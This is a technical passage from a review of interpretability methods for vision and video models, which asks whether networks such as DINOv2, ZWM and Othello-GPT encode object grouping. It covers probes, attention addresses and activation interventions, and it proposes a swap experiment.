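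Simple and complex probes should also be compared. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes that a stronger probe may recover information that is not easily accessible in the network. A result that appears only with the strongest probe is therefore weaker evidence that the network itself has grouped the patches. Probes should be tested on scenes that were not used to train them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes a vision-language model for relations between people and machines on construction sites, keeps both pictures of each matched pair in the same data split so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a scene from training. Even then, as the paper notes, probe accuracy shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

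### The same object or the same kind of object

A probe could score well on ADE20K by checking whether two patches are close together and look like parts of the same kind of object, such as a mug. If two mugs were side by side, such a probe would often classify patches from different mugs as belonging to the same object.

To test whether the vectors contain only category information, Li and colleagues trained a probe that assigns each patch to a category and then compares the categories. It does worse than the quadratic probe, so the vectors contain more than category. Li and colleagues also tested the quadratic probe on a picture of two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. Across the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe gets better at telling the identical cars apart, but towards the last layers it treats all the red cars as the same object.

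Li and colleagues prove that a transformer layer processes two patches identically if they have the same content and the same position code, so only position can distinguish identical cars in a picture. They also subtracted the patch vectors of one car from those of three copies elsewhere in the picture, and the differences fell into three clear clusters, one per copy. They take this as a sign that the vectors encode object identity, but if position shifts every patch vector of a copy in a similar way, the same clusters would appear without any code for objects.

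Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined how distance and category affect such a probe. For two patches on the same object, the probability that the probe answers "same" falls with their distance d, measured in patches:

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on COCO, the probability falls from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ is about 5.5 and the floor c is about 0.43. In a related measurement on ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5 percent for the smallest objects to 61.6 percent for the largest. Singal finds the same decline with three kinds of probe and concludes that the network binds patches into objects only over a limited range.

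The decline could also come from the probes' training pairs. Singal balances the numbers of same-object and different-object pairs but matches their distances only when analysing the results. Patches far apart usually belong to different objects, so any probe that can recover position from the vectors could learn to label distant pairs "different". This could affect all three kinds of probe, so their agreement doesn't show that the network itself represents large objects less coherently.

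Singal also finds that the probe is 12 to 13 points worse at telling two objects apart when they belong to the same category. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changes this gap. A classifier based on cosine similarity has a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Here too the probe may have learned a shortcut, because two patches from the same category are more likely to belong to the same object. For objects with labelled parts, the probe links a handle to its mug as readily as it links two patches within the whole mug, so it doesn't treat the handle as a separate object.

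### Looking inside attention

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts by choosing pairs carefully, and it uses no trained probe. Both patches in a pair lie on objects of the same category, and same-object and different-object pairs have the same offsets. For every pair of patches on one zebra that are three columns and one row apart, the comparison includes a pair with the same offset that spans two zebras. The paper scores each measure by its AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair gets a higher score than a random different-object pair, so chance is 0.5. Before the matching, closeness alone achieved an AUC of 0.79 on same-category pairs, so an ordinary probe could score well using only distance.

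The paper applies this test to different parts of eight transformers. Each transformer passes information between patches through units called attention heads. In each head, every patch has a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value passes to the first. Cosine similarity between ordinary patch vectors reaches an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best measures based on queries and keys reach 0.62 to 0.81. Similarity between values is a better guide to category than the query and key measures are.

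The paper uses labels from one set of photographs to choose the best head, then tests that head on other photographs. The higher scores show that comparing whole patch vectors can miss much of the available information, though an arbitrary head may not separate objects.

In the selected heads, patches on the same object tend to read from the same region. The paper summarises where patch i reads by an attention address:

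μ_i = Σ A_ij · p_j, over all patches j

Here A_ij is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j, and p_j is the position of patch j. A patch that divides its attention equally between columns 4 and 8 of row 10 has the address (10, 6), although it gives no attention to the patch there. In DINOv2, addresses distinguish different parts of one person from the same parts of different people with an AUC of 0.935. When the experimenters pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address, and moving one copy changed its address but hardly changed the other's.

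These heads distinguish the copies in layer 10 of 12, whereas Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars near the top of DINOv2-Large. The networks differ in size, but the results are compatible because a head can detect a difference between objects even when that difference makes up little of the patch vectors as a whole. This makes it more plausible that the feature readout missed information stored in ZWM.

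MAE is a closer comparison because it also learns by restoring hidden patches. Singal's probe reaches an AUC of only 0.54 on MAE's vectors, but MAE's best queries or keys reach at least 0.62 on the harder matched pairs. Singal tested a single layer, and MAE's strongest heads are in its last layers. A masked network can therefore show almost no sign of object membership in one measurement and a clearer sign in another.

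### Probing a video world model

None of these same-object tests uses a network that predicts video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trains linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA2 and VideoMAE-v2 for tasks such as distinguishing possible from impossible events, but it first pools the activations over space and time into one vector per clip. That vector can't show whether a particular patch belongs to the mug or the tray.

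In BabyZWM's physics test, Aw and colleagues measured attention from a patch on the moving object to the 16 patches showing the hand, to fixed background patches and to random ones. In the deeper layers, attention went disproportionately to the hand. This suggests that the network links the object's motion to the hand, though they caution that attention weights are only indirect evidence. They didn't test whether patches on an object's body and handle attend to the same places.

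An experimenter could test whether ZWM stores objects or assembles them in response to a poke by giving it a photograph with no patches from a second frame and applying the matched-pair test to its vectors, queries and keys. The same test would suit SpelkeNet's image activations, which can't depend on the poke. Photographs of two-coloured mugs and touching plates would again prevent texture from revealing which patches belong to the same object. Failing to find a grouping before the poke would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the experimenter might have tested the wrong head or layer.

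## Changing activations and watching the prediction

A probe may be able to decode from a network's activations that a mug's body and handle belong to one object, but the network may not use that information. For example, suppose a layer has two units, one carrying the motion that a patch picks up from its neighbours and the other equal to 1 on the mug and −1 on the tray. If the next layer multiplies the second unit by zero, a probe can still read object membership from it perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the predicted motion. Testing whether the network uses a signal therefore requires changing the signal and checking whether the prediction changes.

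### Removing, adding and swapping a signal

An activation intervention usually starts with a direction d of length 1 in the space of activations, often taken from a probe. The dot product h · d is the amount of that direction in an activation vector h. Ablation removes it, steering adds more of it, and swapping replaces it with the amount from a second run of the network on a different input:

ablation: h′ = h − (h · d) d

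steering: h′ = h + α d

swapping: h′ = h + (h_B · d − h · d) d

α is the steering strength, and h_B is the vector at the same place in the second run. The table shows each method applied to h = (4, 2) with d = (0.6, 0.8), α = 2 and h_B · d = −1.

| Method | New vector | Amount of d |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Ablation | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Steering | (5.2, 3.6) | 6 |
| Swapping | (1, −2) | −1 |

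Ablation can overstate or understate how much a network relies on a signal. If membership is always 1 or −1, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, which alone may change the output. If the network keeps a second copy of the signal, ablating one copy may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the signal. Strong steering can disrupt almost any network, so it needs a comparison with equally strong steering in a random direction. The advantage of swapping is that the new value comes from a real input and the experimenter can say in advance what the output should become.

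### Matching a simple model to the network

To work out what a swap should do, the experimenter needs a simple model of the computation. Let m be the motion imposed on the mug's body, and let s be 1 if the body and handle belong to the same object and 0 if they don't. The handle's predicted motion is then y = s × m.

A causal abstraction is a match between interventions on such a simple model and interventions on the network. It requires a translation τ that reads the value of s from some of the network's activations. The match holds if changing s in the simple model always has the same result as changing the corresponding activations in the network:

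y_network(x; h ← h_B) = y_simple(m; s ← τ(h_B))

For a whole mug and a poke of 10 pixels, both sides start with y = 10. If the experimenter swaps in activations from a picture where the two parts are separate, s becomes 0 and the handle should stay still. The reverse swap should make a separate part move by 10 pixels. Real networks match only approximately, so the experimenter can report the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

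The match concerns internal parts, so it can hold for one network and fail for another with identical outputs. But the translation τ has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the grouping itself, as an overly flexible probe could.

### Editing a board inside a sequence model

An early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. A version trained on games that used only three of the four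 possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02 percent, so Othello-GPT wasn't just recalling games.

A probe with two layers could read the contents of each square from the activations. To test whether Othello-GPT used them, the group adjusted the activations until the probe reported a board with one square changed:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector at the latest move, p is the probe, B′ is the desired board, L is the difference between the probe's output and B′, and α is the step size. They edited the activations from the fourth layer onwards. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

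They ran 1,000 tests with boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 with boards that can't. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Can arise in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Cannot arise in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

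The impossible boards are the stricter test, because no training game could have contained examples of legal moves on them. When the group changed one square at a time and measured the effect on a predicted move, the squares that made the move legal almost always had a larger effect than the others.

The original linear probes had error rates above 20 percent, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Whether the disc is black or white depends on the product of that code and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute. Linear probes worked when trained on "mine" and "yours" labels, and adding vectors to the activations was enough to control the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*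 (2023) also found a linear code, and edited a single layer instead of successive layers.

A world model could use a similarly relative code. It might mark patches by whether they move with the poke, and a probe trained to assign them to object 1 or object 2 could miss this. Images are also harder than Othello because they don't come with a complete list of what the network should represent.

### Moving the foreground in an image generator

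Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. The version they used had been trained without depth data. They generated pictures in 15 steps and kept 617 of them. They used a separate network to outline the most conspicuous object in each picture and another to estimate depth. Linear probes trained on 246 of the pictures could predict both the outline and the depth from the activations for the other 371.

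For each of these 371 pictures, they shifted the foreground outline in five random ways, each time by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and ran the remaining steps with the same prompt and starting noise. They treated depth similarly, but edited the first three steps. The table shows how well the pictures matched the shifted target.

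| Edited quantity | Measure | Original picture | Picture after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Median Dice, higher is better | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth | Median root-mean-square error, lower is better | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Dice is another measure of overlap, and a Dice score of D corresponds to an IoU of D/(2 − D). The foreground's IoU with its target therefore rose from 0.30 to 0.53. The original IoU of 0.30 is well above zero because a large object still overlaps its own shifted outline.

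These results are good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses its early representation of layout. However, the Dice score covers only the foreground, so it would not reveal unwanted changes to the background. The foreground may also contain more than one object. If two mugs stand side by side in front of a wall, both could be part of the foreground, and moving them together would count as a success.

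The same study gives a real example of a signal that is easy to read but has little effect. The probe could outline the foreground as well at the last step as at the fifth, but editing the later steps did not effectively move the foreground, because its position was largely set by then.

### Changing motion in video networks

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses steering to reverse a rolling ball in several video diffusion models, which generate clips by removing noise. A probe provides a rightward direction with a separate vector for each video token. At one block of the network, the experimenters turn each token's activation partway towards its vector, but only in the early, noisy phase. They use only random seeds for which the ball would otherwise roll left, and they keep the seed the same, so they can attribute any rightward roll to the edit. In every model they tested,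 the probe's direction reversed the ball much more often than the control and more often than a text prompt.

This shows that the direction influences the generated motion. But the edit changes tokens across the whole video, including the background, and the score measures only which way the ball rolls. A test of object structure would need two balls rolling left and an edit to only one ball's tokens. If the network represents the balls separately, only that ball should turn around.

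*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that some attention heads about a third of the way through V-JEPA2 and VideoMAE-v2 draw mainly on nearby patches and moments. Suppressing this local processing made the networks much worse at telling possible events from impossible ones and at tasks that depend on frame order, but hardly affected how well they classified photographs. General damage to the networks would probably have hurt photograph classification too.

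The paper also finds that steering the direction of motion requires coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions, because the networks represent direction as a circle. For example, if a two-dimensional circle represents "right" as (1, 0) and "up" as (0, 1), adding 1 to the second number changes "right" to (1, 1), which is diagonal. Changing "right" to "up" also requires lowering the first number to 0. A separate probe judged whether the steering had worked, so the result shows that the edit changed what the activations encode, but not that it changed a predicted scene. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) also edits the activations of a VideoMAE encoder without changing its weights.

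In the deeper layers, many different patches carry the ball's direction. The paper treats this as evidence that the networks don't keep a separate record of each object's state. But the main motion tests use videos of a single ball, which don't require the networks to keep two directions apart. If patches elsewhere in the picture also carry an object's motion, changing only the object's own patches may not be enough to edit that motion.

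### Disturbing the same-object signal

Li and colleagues made the most direct intervention on object membership. They trained a quadratic probe to detect whether two patches belong to the same object. They used its weights to extract a "binding" component from each patch vector in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled these components among the patches of the image. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a category, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects. Both segmentation scores are mIoU in percent, and a lower training loss is better.

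| Share of binding components shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |

Complete shuffling lowered the instance score by a fifth and the semantic score by a ninth, as one would expect if the component helps to tell objects apart. Li and colleagues also did the opposite, using human outlines to give every patch on an object the same average component. This raised the instance score to 37.02 but slightly lowered the semantic score, to 43.59.

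They retrained the segmentation heads, the small networks that turn DINOv2's activations into segments, for these tests. A retrained head can learn to use information that DINOv2 doesn't use, so the higher training loss is better evidence that DINOv2's later layers use the component. But shuffling gives each patch part of another patch's vector, and that part may encode position or texture as well as object membership. Shuffling a random component of the same size would show how much of the damage is specific to binding.

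Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the signal "actively guides attention". Their evidence is a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 between the probe's scores and the attention weights in the middle layers, so the scores account for at most 4 percent of the variation in the weights. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on other tasks. Singal considers a causal test the clearest next step and suggests intervening on positional information. If changing only the position component of two distant patches on a mug strengthened the same-object signal between them, that would show the signal depends on apparent distance.

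These edits affect every object in the picture at once, and DINOv2 doesn't predict motion, so the edits can't show whether the handle would stop following the mug.

### Attention to the hand

ZWM predicts motion, but the evidence from its attention patterns is observational. In the deeper layers, a moved object's patches attend to the hand more than to background or random patches. Aw and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across the physics categories, and they also found several individual attention heads that consistently follow the hand. They write that further work is needed to confirm that these heads play a causal role.

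Distance is another possible explanation, because the hand is usually next to the object it moves, while the background patches in the comparison lie along the top and bottom of the image. The randomly chosen patches are also a weak comparison, because most are hidden and contain only the placeholder vector.

An experimenter could test whether the attention link from the object to the hand affects the prediction by cutting it. Suppose an object patch gives 50 percent of its attention to the hand, 30 percent to the object's old position and 20 percent to the table. Cutting the link means setting the hand's share to zero and rescaling the other two to 60 and 40 percent. If the hand still moves in the prediction but the object now stays behind, the object's predicted motion depends on the link. Cutting an equally strong link to a nearby patch of table should have less effect. The experimenter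 might have to cut the link in several layers, since information about the hand could also reach the object through other patches. Even a clear result would only show how the network predicts the effect of a push. It would not show how the network determines which patches belong to the object.

### Slots as a reference case

In a slot model, the experimenter knows where to make the edit. A common type of decoder turns each slot k into its own picture x_k and mask m_k, then combines them:

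x̂ = Σ m_k · x_k, over all slots k

If one slot contains only the mug, changing the slot's position information moves the mug. The masks of the tray and table expand to fill the gap because the masks add up to 1 at every pixel. The decoder processes each slot separately, so the pictures decoded from the other slots stay the same and the edit moves only the mug by design. If a slot has captured the mug and tray together, the edit moves both. When the model also predicts the next frame, slots may exchange information, so an edit that moves the mug could correctly move a spoon that the mug pushes.

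An experimenter could use this known structure to check the poking procedure by training a slot model to predict motion from a poke, extracting co-movement segments and comparing them with the model's own slot masks. If the model represents the mug and tray in one slot, poking the mug should produce a segment containing both. If the segment contained only the mug, the boundary would have come from another part of the procedure, such as the flow measurement or the threshold.

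SpelkeBench doesn't test whether poking recovers a slot model's own grouping, because it compares segments with human outlines. Its results include Adaptive Slot Attention, but those segments came from the model's slots, not from pokes. A slot model that groups things differently from people would score badly even if poking recovered its grouping perfectly.

### Swapping "same object" for "different objects"

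The missing experiment would combine a poke with an edit to the activations. It needs pairs of photographs that look nearly alike, such as one long wooden block and two short blocks placed end to end. It would go as follows:

1. Collect many such pairs, matched for position, colour and lighting, with an unrelated object such as a spoon in each picture.
2. In each photograph, pull the left end 10 pixels to the left, away from the right end, and record how far the network predicts the right end will move. Keep the pairs for which it predicts that the right end follows only when the block is in one piece.
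3. On some of these pairs, train a probe to tell from the activations whether the two ends share an object, and check it on the others.
4. On the remaining pairs, replace the part of the activations that the probe uses with the corresponding part from the other photograph.
5. Repeat the same pull with the same random seeds and measure the right end again.
6. Make the swap in the opposite direction, and repeat both swaps with random directions in place of the probe's.

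Whether two patches are on the same object depends on both patches, so the swap has to cover both ends. Suppose the long block has the code 1 at both ends, while the two short blocks have −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Copying only the right-hand code to the long block would change nothing, since it is already 1 there, but copying both codes would make the long block's ends differ.

If the probe uses several directions, let P be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The edited vector for a patch on the long block is then:

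h′ = h_long − PᵀP h_long + PᵀP h_short

The experimenter can score the result by how far the prediction moves from one case to the other:

switch = (y_long − y_swapped) / (y_long − y_short)

If the right end moves 9 pixels in the long block, 1 pixel in the short blocks and 2 pixels after the swap, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. A score near 1 means a complete switch, and one near 0 means no change. The spoon's motion should stay the same throughout.

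The possible explanations of co-movement predict different results:

| How the network works | Long block with "different objects" swapped in | Short blocks with "same object" swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a stored grouping | Right end stays behind | Right block follows |
| It stores a grouping but doesn't use it | Right end still follows | Right block still stays |
| It groups patches only in response to a poke | Changes only if the edit comes after the poke | Changes only if the edit comes after the poke |
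| It passes motion across continuous surfaces | Changes only if the edit affects the patches at the join | Changes only if the edit affects the patches at the join |
| It uses no such signal, and the edit damages it | Motion becomes weak or blurred | Right block doesn't follow coherently |

The right-hand column is the more convincing test. Many kinds of damage could stop the end of a block from moving, but damage is unlikely to make a separate block move as a whole by the correct distance.

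A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because later layers could restore the original grouping from the visible join, as Othello-GPT restored a disc. The experimenter should therefore begin by swapping the entire vectors for both blocks in several layers. If that changes the prediction, the experimenter can then swap only the probe's directions. If it doesn't, the relevant information probably lies in other patches or layers.

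A swap can also change the prediction through a unit that normally has no effect on it. Suppose one unit is 1 for a single object and −1 for separate objects, but later layers ignore it. Another unit is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would respond if it changed. A direction that combines the two equally still distinguishes the photographs. Swapping along it from the long block to the short ones changes the units from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the prediction may then switch because the second unit changed. The experimenter can rule this out by checking that every part of the direction that affects the prediction also differs between the unedited photographs.

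SpelkeNet and PSI are well suited to this experiment because their image activations don't depend on the poke. An experimenter could edit the activations once and then poke either block in any suitable direction. If the activations store a grouping, the edit should change the predictions for all of these pokes. In ZWM, patches from the two frames exchange information throughout the network, so both runs would need matching pokes.

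Aw and colleagues report no activation interventions on ZWM. The segmentation results for CWM, SpelkeNet and PSI also come from changes to the input, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tried the swap on these networks.
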